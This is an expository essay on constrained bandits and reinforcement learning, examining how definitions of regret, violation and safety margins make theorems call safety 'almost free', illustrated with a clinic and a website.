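# Where the cost of safety goes in results that call it almost free

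## What it means to say that safety is almost free

Many machine-learning systems learn by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. These trials can do harm, and so can the behaviour the system eventually settles on. Researchers therefore add safety constraints, which limit what the system may do or how much damage it may cause on average. Because a constraint rules out some options, one would expect it to reduce performance or increase the amount of data the system needs. Some learning theorists try to calculate the size of these effects. For language models, there is a separate experimental literature on the "alignment tax", meaning the capability, compute, money or time that developers give up to make a system safer.

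Much of the theoretical work finds that safety requirements make learning little or no harder. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, write that "imposing requirements does not make a learning problem harder". Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, conclude that a "safety constraint hardly increases the sample complexity". Both claims rest on proofs, but what they guarantee depends on a few definitions that one-line summaries leave out.

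### Bandits and regret

Suppose a clinic has several treatments for one condition and does not know which works best. It treats patients one at a time and sees how each one does, but never learns how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Theorists call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the textbook version, which has K arms (the treatments) and T rounds (the patients). Each arm a has a fixed but unknown mean reward μ(a) between 0 and 1. The clinic has to balance trying less-tested treatments to learn more about them against using the one that looks best so far, which will probably give the current patient a better outcome.

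Regret is the total reward a learner loses, over all rounds, compared with a stated reference policy. In the plain bandit the reference is the best arm, played every time. If m is the mean reward of that arm and a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms the learner actually chose, then

R(T) = m·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the best treatment cures 70% of patients and the clinic gives 200 people one that cures 60%, the regret grows by 20 expected cures. A clinic whose regret keeps growing in proportion to T is not learning. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

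### Why regret grows like √T and accuracy costs 1/ε²

Suppose the clinic alternates between two treatments. After t patients, each observed cure rate lies within roughly 1/√t of the true one, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The clinic drops the worse treatment as soon as the two error ranges stop overlapping. While they still overlap, the true gap between the treatments cannot be much more than 1/√t, so the clinic has lost at most about t × 1/√t = √t cures by giving some patients the worse treatment. A larger gap loses more cures per patient, but the clinic detects it sooner. With K arms and the logarithmic factors included, Slivkins's version of this rule has regret of order √(KT log T).

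The rule achieves this rate because it adapts to results as they come in. If a clinic instead fixes the length of its trial in advance and then commits to the winner, the bound is of order T^(2/3). For a million patients, that is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for the adaptive rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

No method improves on √T in the worst case, for the same reason that a slightly biased coin is hard to detect. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability (1+ε)/2, and being right 99% of the time either way, takes more than 1/(4ε²) flips. Slivkins proves this for every decision rule. So if one treatment is better than the rest by only about 1/√T, T patients are too few to identify it reliably, and the clinic loses about 1/√T of a cure, on average, for each of the many patients who get a worse treatment. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement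 Learning* (2016) restates the result with an explicit constant, showing that for any algorithm, some environment with A arms causes an expected regret of at least √(AT)/24. For two treatments and a million patients, that is about 59 cures, which no method can be sure of avoiding.

Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best one allowed. It is closely related to regret. A regret of √T over T patients is an average loss of 1/√T each, and setting that equal to ε gives T = 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many patients. This scaling holds with or without safety constraints. A theorem that a safe learner needs "about 1/ε² samples" therefore shows that its sample complexity grows at the same rate as an unconstrained learner's, but does not give the factor multiplying 1/ε².

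### What O, Ω and the tilde leave out

Theorists rarely write their bounds out in full. Saying that regret is O(√T) means that, for some constant c, regret stays below c√T once T is large enough. The notation doesn't specify c, how large T must be, or any terms that grow more slowly than √T. Ω is the corresponding notation for lower bounds. A tilde, as in Õ(√T), means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors. These omissions are reasonable, partly because the constants often reflect the method of proof more than the problem. Slivkins remarks that the proof technique he teaches usually gives worse constants than a more careful argument would.

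Stating regret only in big-O terms makes quite different increases look alike. Suppose an unconstrained clinic has regret √T, and one safety method raises it to √T + 1,000 while another raises it to 10√T. Both are O(√T), so an abstract could truthfully describe either method as matching the unconstrained rate.

| Patients (T) | Unconstrained: √T | Fixed fee: √T + 1,000 | Multiplier: 10√T |
|---|---|---|---|
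| 2,500 | 50 | 1,050 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |

The fixed fee becomes negligible as the clinic grows, but the multiplier does not. Below roughly 12,300 patients, though, the multiplier causes a smaller loss than the fee. For a clinic with a few hundred patients, the fixed-fee bound is uninformative, since nobody can lose more than T cures on T patients.

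The difference is starker in sample complexity. To bring the average loss under 0.01 per patient, the unconstrained clinic needs 10,000 patients, the clinic with a fixed amount added to its regret needs about 137,000, and the clinic with its regret multiplied by 10 needs a million. To bring it under 0.001, they need one million, 2.6 million and 100 million. At every level of accuracy, multiplying regret by 10 multiplies the number of patients needed by 100.

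Real algorithms differ in the same way. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to test new designs for its web page without letting its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any point. The obvious method, saving up revenue on the old design before testing anything, multiplies the worst-case regret, while their method only adds a term to it.

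### Decisions in sequence, and a limit on harm

Most treatments run over several visits, and what the doctor does at one visit affects the patient's condition at the next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the patient's condition), actions (the doses), a reward at each step, and probabilities of moving from one state to another given the action. The learner does not know these probabilities at the start. An episode is one patient's course of H visits. A policy is a rule that assigns a dose, or a lottery over doses, to each condition at each visit. A bandit is the special case with a single state.

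Learning takes more data when decisions come in sequences. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, even an unconstrained learner needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best total reward. For ten conditions, five doses and four visits, SAH³ is 3,200. If each visit yields a reward of at most 1, the total is at most 4, and getting within 0.2 of the best total takes about 80,000 patients, ignoring constant factors.

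The terms that O-notation drops can be large even without a safety constraint. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that earlier algorithms with supposedly optimal regret had an "enormous burn-in cost", because their bounds contained an additional term of order H³S²A. In the clinic just described, that term is 32,000, and the leading term, √(SAH³T) for T patients, is smaller than that until patient 320,000.

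A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a threshold b and a cost for each step. The task is now to earn as much expected reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost of an episode at or below b. This limit applies to the average over patients, so the total cost for a particular patient may exceed b.

Papers differ in how strictly they apply the limit. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, distinguish relaxed feasibility, where the learner's final policy may exceed the threshold by up to ε, from strict feasibility, where it may not exceed it at all. They report that learning a CMDP is "no more challenging than learning unconstrained MDPs when small violations are allowed". Neither definition restricts what the learner does before it reaches its final policy. A hard constraint is one that must hold in every round or episode,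 including while the learner is still exploring.

### Two margins

Suppose the clinic sets its threshold at an average of 10 days of side effects per patient and has three regimens. The gentle one causes 2 days of side effects, and 40 of every hundred patients recover. The standard one causes 7 days, and 60 recover. The intensive one causes 13 days, and 80 recover.

A clinic that knew nothing about any of them could not guarantee that it would respect the limit with its first patient. Huang and colleagues point out that, in general, a learner without prior information cannot guarantee zero violations during exploration. They therefore assume a baseline policy that is given to the learner in advance and known to be safe. In other work, the baseline is known to earn an acceptable reward. In the clinic's case, the baseline is the standard regimen, which it has used for years.

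Two distances from the threshold now matter:

```
Average days of side effects per patient

0       2                   7           10          13
|-------|-------------------|-----------|-----------|
     gentle             standard      limit     intensive
        <------------ ρ = 8 ------------>
                            <-- κ = 3 -->
```

The Slater margin, ρ, is the largest slack by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. The gentle regimen has the lowest cost, so ρ = 10 − 2 = 8. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, describe it as a measure of the size of the feasible region, the set of permitted policies. The baseline margin, κ, is the slack by which the supplied baseline is known to satisfy the constraint, here 10 − 7 = 3.

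κ can never be larger than ρ. The baseline is itself one of the policies in the search for the largest slack, so the winner of that search has at least as much slack as the baseline. The two numbers would coincide only if the clinic happened to start from its gentlest regimen and knew its exact cost.

ρ depends only on the problem, while κ also depends on what is known from the clinic's records. If the clinic could establish from them only that the standard regimen causes at most 8 days of side effects, κ would drop to 2, even though no patient would be worse off. A problem can therefore have plenty of room even when the learner can safely use very little of it at the start.

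Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Liu and colleagues and Vaswani and colleagues write ζ for the Slater margin, while Huang and colleagues write Δ. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), when comparing earlier results, treats the parameter from Slater's condition as the safety margin of the initial policy, called κ here. A bound that contains "the Slater constant" may therefore contain either margin, and the difference matters because the two are 8 and 3 in the example.

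### Three questions for an "almost free" theorem

If safety multiplies the leading term by a plain number, the safe learner is slower by a constant factor. Often the multiplier is instead something like 1/ρ or 1/κ, which is harmless when the safety constraints leave plenty of room and ruinous when they leave little. If safety adds a separate term, such as the 1,000 above, its importance depends on how many rounds the learner will run in practice.

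Before round one, the clinic already had a safe regimen and years of records on it. Obtaining these cost money and quite possibly harmed earlier patients, but the new study's regret and sample complexity include neither the expense nor the harm. In other theorems, the learner is given the mathematical form of the constraint in advance, or a mentor it may ask. Any of these assumptions can be reasonable, but a clinic that lacks what is assumed still has to obtain it.

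Liu and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that respects the threshold. For the clinic, that policy is a coin toss between the standard and the intensive regimen, which averages exactly 10 days of side effects and 70 recoveries per hundred patients. (An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomize, but a CMDP may not.) A clinic that tosses the coin from the first day therefore has zero regret, even though it has ten fewer recoveries per hundred patients than it would with the intensive regimen, for as long as it operates. Over a million patients, that is 100,000 fewer recoveries, a hundred times the roughly 1,000 lost to learning if regret is about √T. The clinic may well think the limit is worth the larger loss, which no learning algorithm could have avoided, but the theorem bounds only the loss from learning.

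## How the definitions of regret and violation lower the reported cost

The clinic that chooses between its standard and intensive regimens by coin toss forgoes ten recoveries per hundred patients, yet its regret is zero. An example with only two actions makes it easier to see why regret leaves out this loss. In every round, a learner picks either a risky action, which earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, or a safe action, which earns a reward of 0.2 at no cost. The expected cost per round may not exceed 0.25.

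Without the limit, the learner would take the risky action every time and earn 1 per round. With it, the learner can take the risky action at most a quarter of the time, so it can earn at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 per round. Regret is measured against this mixture, so a learner that plays it from the first round has zero regret, even though it earns 600 less over 1,000 rounds than it would without the limit.

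### Which policy to compare with

Papers define "the best safe policy" differently. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) uses the best mixture of actions that satisfies the constraints in expectation. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) requires every action to satisfy the constraint and compares the learner with the best fixed action that does so. In the example, only the safe action qualifies under the second definition, so the benchmark falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

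A learner that never takes the risky action loses 0.80 per round against the unconstrained optimum, 0.20 against the best safe mixture, and nothing against the best action that is always permitted. Two theorems can therefore both guarantee regret of order √T while one guarantees twice as much long-run reward, because it measures regret against a stronger benchmark.

The argument for leaving out the 0.60 is that no learner could have gained it without breaking the limit on side effects. If a regulator sets that limit for the clinic, the lost recoveries result from the regulation. Including the 0.60 would also mean that every learner that respects the limit has regret of at least 0.60T against the unconstrained optimum, so the growth rate of regret could no longer distinguish a good safe learner from one that learns nothing.

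I see no problem with using this definition to rank algorithms. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to impose the limit or where to set it, because it counts the cost of the limit itself as zero.

### The dual variable as a price

Many of these algorithms already estimate a quantity that can be used to calculate the unreported loss of reward. Suppose the threshold in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.26. The learner can then take the risky action in one more round out of a hundred. Each such switch gains 0.8, so the average reward rises by 0.008, or 0.8 per unit of threshold. This rate is the dual variable, λ. For the learner to take the risky action every round, the threshold would have to rise by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.8 gives the unreported loss of 0.60.

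With more than two actions, the benefit of loosening the threshold slightly depends on where the threshold is. At the clinic's limit of 10 days of side effects, allowing one more day adds about 3.3 recoveries per hundred patients, since moving everyone from the standard to the intensive regimen adds 20 recoveries and 6 days. If the limit were below 7 days, one more day would add 4 recoveries. Above 13 days it would add none, because every patient could already have the intensive regimen. Each further day adds the same number or fewer, so multiplying the current gain per day by the number of days until the limit has no effect may overstate the recoveries lost to the constraint but cannot understate them.

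An upper limit on the price requires only one policy with some slack. The limit is the reward that policy gives up, relative to the best safe policy, divided by its slack. If a unit of slack were worth more than that, the learner could gain by mixing in a little of the cautious policy. In the example, the safe action gives up 0.20 and has slack 0.25, which yields 0.8 again, this time exactly the true price. A cruder limit divides the largest possible reward, H for an episode of H steps, by the Slater margin ρ. This gives H/ρ, or 4 in the example. A narrow margin therefore allows a high price but doesn't guarantee one.

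The shadow price λ also limits how much a learner can gain by breaking the rule. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) relies on the fact that regret cannot fall much below −λ times the total violation. A learner that always takes the risky action exceeds the threshold by 0.75 per round and has a regret of −0.60 per round. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports negative regret in simulations of an older algorithm, whose policies earned more reward on average than a safe policy could. A low regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding violation.

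### Violations that cancel

Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the expected costs of the policies the learner uses, and b the threshold. Papers add up the excess in two ways:

signed violation = (c₁ − b) + (c₂ − b) + … + (c_T − b)

positive violation = max(0, c₁ − b) + max(0, c₂ − b) + … + max(0, c_T − b)

Suppose the costs alternate between 0 and 0.5. The excess over the limit then alternates between −0.25 and +0.25, so the signed violation is zero after every pair of rounds. The positive violation grows by 0.25 every second round, reaching 0.125T after T rounds, or 125 after 1,000. In the two-action example, the learner produces these costs by playing safe in one round and choosing between the two actions with a fair coin in the next. Its expected rewards alternate between 0.2 and 0.6 and average 0.40, so its regret and signed violation are both zero even though half of its rounds break the limit.

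| Behaviour at threshold 0.25 | Regret | Signed violation | Positive violation | Within the limit every round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe mixture throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Costs alternate between 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125T | No |
| One risky round, then three safe ones | 0 | 0 | 0.1875T | No |
| Risky action throughout | −0.60T | 0.75T | 0.75T | No |
| Safe action throughout | 0.20T | −0.25T | 0 | Yes |

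A hard constraint requires a "yes" in the last column. A sublinear bound on positive violation is weaker because it lets the learner break the limit as long as the average excess shrinks towards zero. All three measures cover the whole learning period, unlike relaxed and strict feasibility.

Many papers call the signed measure "weak" and the positive one "strong". The formulas are easy to confuse because both can contain the "positive part" symbol, which replaces negative values with zero. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies it only after summing the signed differences, so safe episodes still cancel unsafe ones. Preventing this requires putting the symbol inside the sum, so that it applies to each episode's difference separately.

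Signed violation is the right measure for some limits, such as a weekly advertising budget, where an advertiser can underspend on Monday and overspend on Tuesday. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) describe learners that offset violations this way as "banking" safety in one round to use in another, and consider this inappropriate where the limit must hold in every round. For example, a car cannot make up for a crash by driving more carefully the next day.

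Much of the early theory nevertheless used sums. Sridharan and Yoo trace this work to a 2012 paper by Mahdavi and colleagues, which obtained regret of order √T and a summed violation of order T^(3/4) for known, fixed constraints. By 2020 Yu and Neely had reduced the summed violation to a constant. This does not guarantee near-perfect safety, because the alternating learner's summed violation also never exceeds a constant.

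### Why the cheaper algorithms cancelled their errors

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) compares the two measures and analyses four algorithms. Two of them plan with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and have positive regret and positive violation of order √T. The other two use the Lagrangian method described below and have √T bounds only on the signed measures. So a √T bound on positive violation already existed in 2020, and the open question was whether a kind of algorithm that needs less computation could match it.

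The linear programs become large. The first algorithm's program has on the order of S²HA variables for S states, A actions and H steps. That is 2,000 for a clinic with ten conditions, five doses and four visits, but 2 billion if the clinic distinguishes 10,000 conditions. The second algorithm needs only about SAH variables. Its bounds have the same leading term but a much larger additive term, which the paper's summary table omits. For the ten-condition clinic, if any condition can follow any other and we ignore constants and logarithms, the leading term is 160√T for both algorithms. It exceeds the additive term after about 1,300 patients for the first algorithm and after 1.6 billion for the second.

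A Lagrangian method replaces the constraint with a penalty subtracted from the reward, then solves the resulting unconstrained problem. The penalty is a multiplier times the excess cost. The method raises the multiplier if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy stays below it. Müller and colleagues note that most modern safe reinforcement learning algorithms work roughly this way, so the quality of these algorithms' guarantees matters in practice.

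In the two-action example, the actions are equally good when the penalty weight is 0.8, since the risky action is worth 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.40 after the penalty and the safe action is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. The risky action scores higher below that weight and the safe action scores higher above it, so a learner that always picks the higher-scoring action never settles on the mixture. Each risky round raises the weight in proportion to 0.75 and each safe round lowers it in proportion to 0.25, so the learner plays about three safe rounds for every risky one. Its average cost and reward match those of the mixture, but it exceeds the limit by 0.75 in about one round in four, indefinitely.

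Efroni and colleagues suspected that their weaker bounds reflected a real defect in Lagrangian methods, and simulations by Müller and colleagues support this suspicion. In small, randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps, the older Lagrangian algorithms kept swinging between safe and unsafe policies. Changing the learning rate changed the speed of the swings but did not make them smaller. Yet on the signed measures, these algorithms scored better than the replacement that Müller and colleagues propose.

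The researchers had to construct the test problems so that high reward tended to go with high cost, because otherwise the constraint is easy to satisfy and there is little oscillation. The result therefore shows that cancellation happens in practice when safety and reward conflict, but not how often they conflict in applications.

### From signed to positive violation

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) obtained √T bounds for both regret and violation, counting only positive terms. Its modified Lagrangian method requires a known safe policy and more computation than the usual algorithms. The 2024 paper removes both requirements by adding a small bonus for randomness to the reward and a term that restrains the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on constraint violations. As the multiplier changes,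 the learner moves gradually from one action to the other instead of jumping as in the older method, so the swings die down.

The resulting bound on positive regret and positive violation is of order T^0.93, which is barely sublinear. Ignoring constants, the bound on average violation per episode takes roughly 100 trillion episodes to fall to a tenth of its initial value, compared with 100 episodes for a √T bound. The method did far better in simulations, with settings that the researchers chose by experiment. They report that with the theorem's settings, it takes many episodes to show any benefit.

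The difference matters because the claim that a learner is "safe in most episodes" relies on a bound on positive violation. Each episode that exceeds the threshold by at least ε adds at least ε to the total violation, so the number of such episodes is at most the total divided by ε. Suppose there are a million episodes and ε = 0.05. If the positive violation is at most √T = 1,000, at most 20,000 episodes, or 2%, can exceed the threshold by that much. If the bound is T^0.93, about 380,000, the limit is 7.6 million episodes, which is more than the total number, so the bound allows every episode to exceed the threshold by 0.05.

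In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reduced both positive measures to √T without linear programming. Their algorithm sets the penalty rate to zero when the latest policy appears to satisfy the constraint and to (L+1)/ρ when it does not, where L is the number of steps per episode, rather than searching for the right rate. In the two-action example, the higher rate is 2/0.25 = 8, ten times the right one. Exceeding the threshold by v gains at most 0.8v in reward and incurs a penalty of 8v, so an unsafe round cannot offset a poor one, apart from estimation errors that shrink with experience.

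The algorithm needs the margin ρ as an input, and 1/ρ multiplies its regret bound but not its violation bound. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) has the same pattern for bandits that observe some information about each case before acting. The violation bounds alone therefore don't show the harm from a narrow margin.

Allowing more regret can reduce positive violation further. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the threshold at first and relax it as the learner gathers data. They prove that positive violation then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, with regret of order T^(5/6). The dual variable gives the reward lost per unit of tightening. It is 0.8 in the two-action example, so tightening the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20 lowers reward by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04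 per round. In Zuo, Wang and He's method, the amount of tightening shrinks only like t^(−1/6), so the total reward lost over T episodes grows like T^(5/6). For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The constant is also large. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial period, and the length of that period grows at least as fast as H⁹. With four visits per patient (H = 4), that is already about 260,000 patients before the other factors are included. Zuo and colleagues found the theoretical buffer too cautious and multiplied it by 0.00001 in their experiments. The violation stayed near zero, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover an algorithm with a buffer that small.

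The most favourable result of this kind is for a simpler setting. Gangrade and Saligrama study bandits in which each action is a point in d-dimensional space, and the reward and constraint values are unknown linear functions of that point. Over T rounds, one of their algorithms keeps both positive regret and positive violation to order √(d³T). It requires only that some action satisfies the constraints, not a known safe action or a Slater margin.

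In each round the algorithm draws several random perturbations of its current estimates. Each perturbation shifts the reward estimate and the cost estimates in opposite directions by the same random vector, so that with a fixed probability the truly best action looks both permitted and at least as good as it is. The algorithm then plays the action with the highest perturbed reward among those that look permitted. If that action turns out worse or less safe than it looked, playing it has given the algorithm information it lacked.

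Here the margin no longer appears in either bound, and I would count that as a real saving. The total violation is still about 32,000 for ten dimensions and a million rounds, again ignoring constants. The paper cites an earlier lower bound showing that regret and positive violation cannot both grow more slowly than √T. Ruling out all violations requires a known safe action and multiplies the regret bound by a factor that rises as that action's slack shrinks.

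### Expected cost and realised cost

All these measures, including the positive one, use the expected cost of a policy. In the two-action example, a learner that alternates between playing safe and tossing a coin takes the risky action in a quarter of all rounds on average, as does a learner that plays the best safe mixture throughout. They cause the same expected harm, but the first has a positive violation of 0.125T and the second has zero, because positive violation depends on how the risk is spread across rounds. In a clinic, the first learner would expose half the patients to a 50% chance of the risky action and the other half to none, while the second would expose every patient to a 25% chance.

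Hard constraints often have the same limitation. Genalti and colleagues count a hard constraint as satisfied when the average cost is below the threshold, with the average taken over the randomness in both the strategy and the cost. Suppose nine in ten patients on the clinic's standard regimen have 5 days of side effects and the tenth has 25. The average is 7 days, so the regimen meets a limit of 10 even though a tenth of the patients exceed it by 15 days.

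Zuo and colleagues mention automated anaesthesia as a reason for stricter measures of violation, since a few severe breaches there may do irreversible harm. But their positive violation would not count such a breach in an individual patient if the policy's expected cost were within the limit.

The rule used by Sridharan and Yoo is closer to what a patient might expect, because it applies to each action the learner plays and so forbids choosing at random between a permitted and a forbidden action. But a permitted treatment can still turn out badly for a particular person if the constraint concerns its average effect. Protecting each patient requires knowing how often extreme outcomes occur, and when they are rare, this takes more data than estimating an average.

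A stricter rule can also reduce reward far more. If the clinic had to keep every patient within 10 days, it could no longer use the standard regimen. Assuming that the gentle regimen never exceeds the limit and the intensive one sometimes does, the clinic could use only the gentle one, and recoveries would fall from 70 to 40 per hundred patients. The clinic's regret would again be zero, because it is measured against the best policy that the stricter rule allows.

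## Conservative exploration and its one-time fee

A limit on total losses is easier to respect than a limit on what happens to each patient. Wu and colleagues describe a company that can show some visitors a bad web page, as long as its revenue never falls too far behind. Limits on total losses provide the strongest theoretical case that safety can come with little loss of performance. Meeting the limit costs the company a one-time amount of revenue, which hardly grows however long the company keeps learning.

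The company has a default page, which it has used for years, and K alternatives. Let μ₀ be the default's average revenue per visitor, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be the fraction of revenue that the company can afford to lose. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the pages it shows, then after every visitor t it needs

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t.

With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the pages shown so far must at every point have earned an average of at least 0.45 per visitor. Unlike the clinic's limit on side effects, this constraint does not lower the benchmark, because the best page earns at least as much as the default and is never ruled out. Regret therefore includes all the earnings lost to caution.

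### Building up a budget

Wu and colleagues call the surplus over the required total the budget. Each visitor who sees the default adds αμ₀ = 0.05 to it. A page that earns 0.6 adds 0.15, one that earns 0.4 subtracts 0.05, and one that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. The company does not know which alternatives are good, so it needs a positive budget before it tests any.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a budget check to a standard bandit method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It does the following for each visitor:

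1. For every alternative, it computes a range that very probably contains the page's true average. After m showings the range extends about √(L/m) on either side of the observed average, where L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of visitors.
2. It picks the page whose range has the highest upper end, as ordinary UCB would. Such a page is either good or still poorly understood.
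3. It works out what the budget would be after showing that page, valuing every showing of an alternative at the lower end of its range.
4. If this pessimistic budget is at least zero, it shows the page. Otherwise it shows the default.

The lower ends of the ranges all start at zero, so the first nine visitors see the default. Together they earn the company 4.5, exactly what it needs from ten visitors, so the tenth can see a new page. For a while the algorithm can test on only one visitor in ten. If the page being tested really earns 0.4, the company could have shown it to every second visitor and still earned enough, but with L = 10 it takes about 60 showings before the lower end of that page's range rises above zero.

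Much of the regret that caution adds comes from not knowing how much budget is left. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that could check the constraint exactly, and its regret was almost the same as that of UCB with no constraint. To estimate the budget better, their own algorithm adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a single error margin for the total, instead of a margin for each arm. When UCB's choice is too risky, the algorithm also looks for another promising arm that the budget allows before falling back on the default. In 70 simulated problems of a million rounds each, these changes cut regret by more than 51% even in the problem where they helped least.

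### Why the fee does not grow

Wu and colleagues use the name BudgetFirst for the method of saving first and testing later. An ordinary bandit algorithm may lose about √(TKL) over T visitors, so the company shows the default until it has saved that much, which takes √(TKL)/(αμ₀) visitors. With K = L = 10 and a million visitors, the possible loss is 10,000 and the saving takes 200,000 visitors. If the company plans for 100 million visitors, the saving takes 2 million. The default may be far worse than the best page, so showing it while saving raises the worst-case regret by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), here 20.

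But BudgetFirst saves far more than it needs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much it needs to save. Suppose the best page earns 0.6 per visitor. Over m visitors, ordinary learning earns about √(KLm) = 10√m less than showing that page throughout. The company only has to earn 0.45 per visitor, so it can fall 0.15m short of the best page's earnings without any savings.

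| Visitors used for learning (m) | Loss against the best page (10√m) | Loss it can afford (0.15m) | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 1,111 | 333 | 167 | 167 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 375 | 125 |
| 4,444 | 667 | 667 | 0 |

The savings needed never exceed 167, whether the company expects a million visitors or a billion. Saving 167 takes about 3,300 showings of the default, each of which earns 0.1 less than the best page, so the whole cost of caution is about 333. In general, if the default earns Δ₀ less than the best page, this calculation gives

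KLΔ₀ / [4αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)],

which does not contain T except through the logarithmic factor L. Yang and colleagues conclude that saving first is not in itself a bad plan. If the company knows μ₀ and Δ₀ and saves only as much as it needs, its regret grows at the best possible rate.

Conservative UCB does not need to know Δ₀, because it returns to the default only when its estimated budget runs short. Once it has found the page that earns 0.6, each showing adds to the budget faster than the default would. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it respects the limit throughout and has regret of order

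√(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB and the second is the fee for safety.

### When the fee stops dominating

The two terms are equal when T = KL/(αμ₀)². For K = L = 10 and μ₀ = 0.5, ignoring constants:

| Permitted loss (α) | Fee | Visitors until ordinary regret matches the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 4 million |

Making the limit ten times stricter multiplies the fee by 10 and the time to break even by 100. At the break-even point, the fee equals ordinary regret, so the bound is twice what it would be without the constraint. The fee falls to a tenth of ordinary regret only after 100 times as many visitors. If breaking even takes 40,000 visitors, reaching that level takes four million. A website with 100,000 visitors a day would get there in 40 days. A clinic that treats 2,000 patients a year would need 20 years to break even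 and 2,000 years to reach four million.

In the proof by Wu and colleagues, the ordinary term has a constant factor of about 2 and the fee has one of up to about 12, which raises the break-even points to 1.4 million and 144 million visitors. These figures are based on worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm may do much better.

The fee is smaller when the default is already good and most alternatives are clearly bad. The algorithm then discards the bad pages quickly, and each return to the default costs little. Wu and colleagues express this with a penalty of

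(6L/αμ₀) × the sum over alternatives i of Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is how much less page i earns than the best page. Suppose α = 0.1 and the default earns only 0.01 less than the best page. If the other nine alternatives earn 0.3 less than the best, the penalty is 1,560. If they lie halfway between the default and the best page, it is 22,800.

This formula always counts the best page at full weight, so the penalty cannot fall below 1,200 here unless the default is itself the best. Yang and colleagues give a sharper bound, which multiplies the fee KL/(αμ₀) by Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀). The fee shrinks most when the default earns nearly as much as the best page, which is when the company has the least to gain from testing. If the default earns 0.1 less than the best page, a fee of 2,000 becomes about 1,300, and if it earns 0.001 less, the fee becomes about 39.

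Simulations by Wu and colleagues agree with the theory. Their default earned 0.5, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB, and its regret rose when they made the limit stricter. This was a mild test, since a company that never experimented would earn only 0.1 less per visitor than with the best alternative.

### Why no algorithm avoids the fee

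*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that if an algorithm's regret against one favoured arm never exceeds B, whatever the true averages are, its regret against some other arm can be of order TK/B. The company is allowed to lose up to αμ₀T compared with its default. Setting B = αμ₀T cancels T and gives K/(αμ₀), which is the fee without its logarithmic factor.

T cancels only because the permitted loss grows with the number of visitors. If the company could afford to lose only 1,000 in total, however long it operated, the same formula would give a fee of 10,000 for a million visitors and 1,000,000 for 100 million visitors. The fee is a one-time payment only if the company will tolerate losing a fixed percentage of its revenue indefinitely, even though it may never lose that much.

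The fee also arises because the company learns about a page only by showing it. An investor, by contrast, can see how a stock performed without buying it, and in problems like that a learner can keep its regret against one favoured option constant with almost no extra loss.

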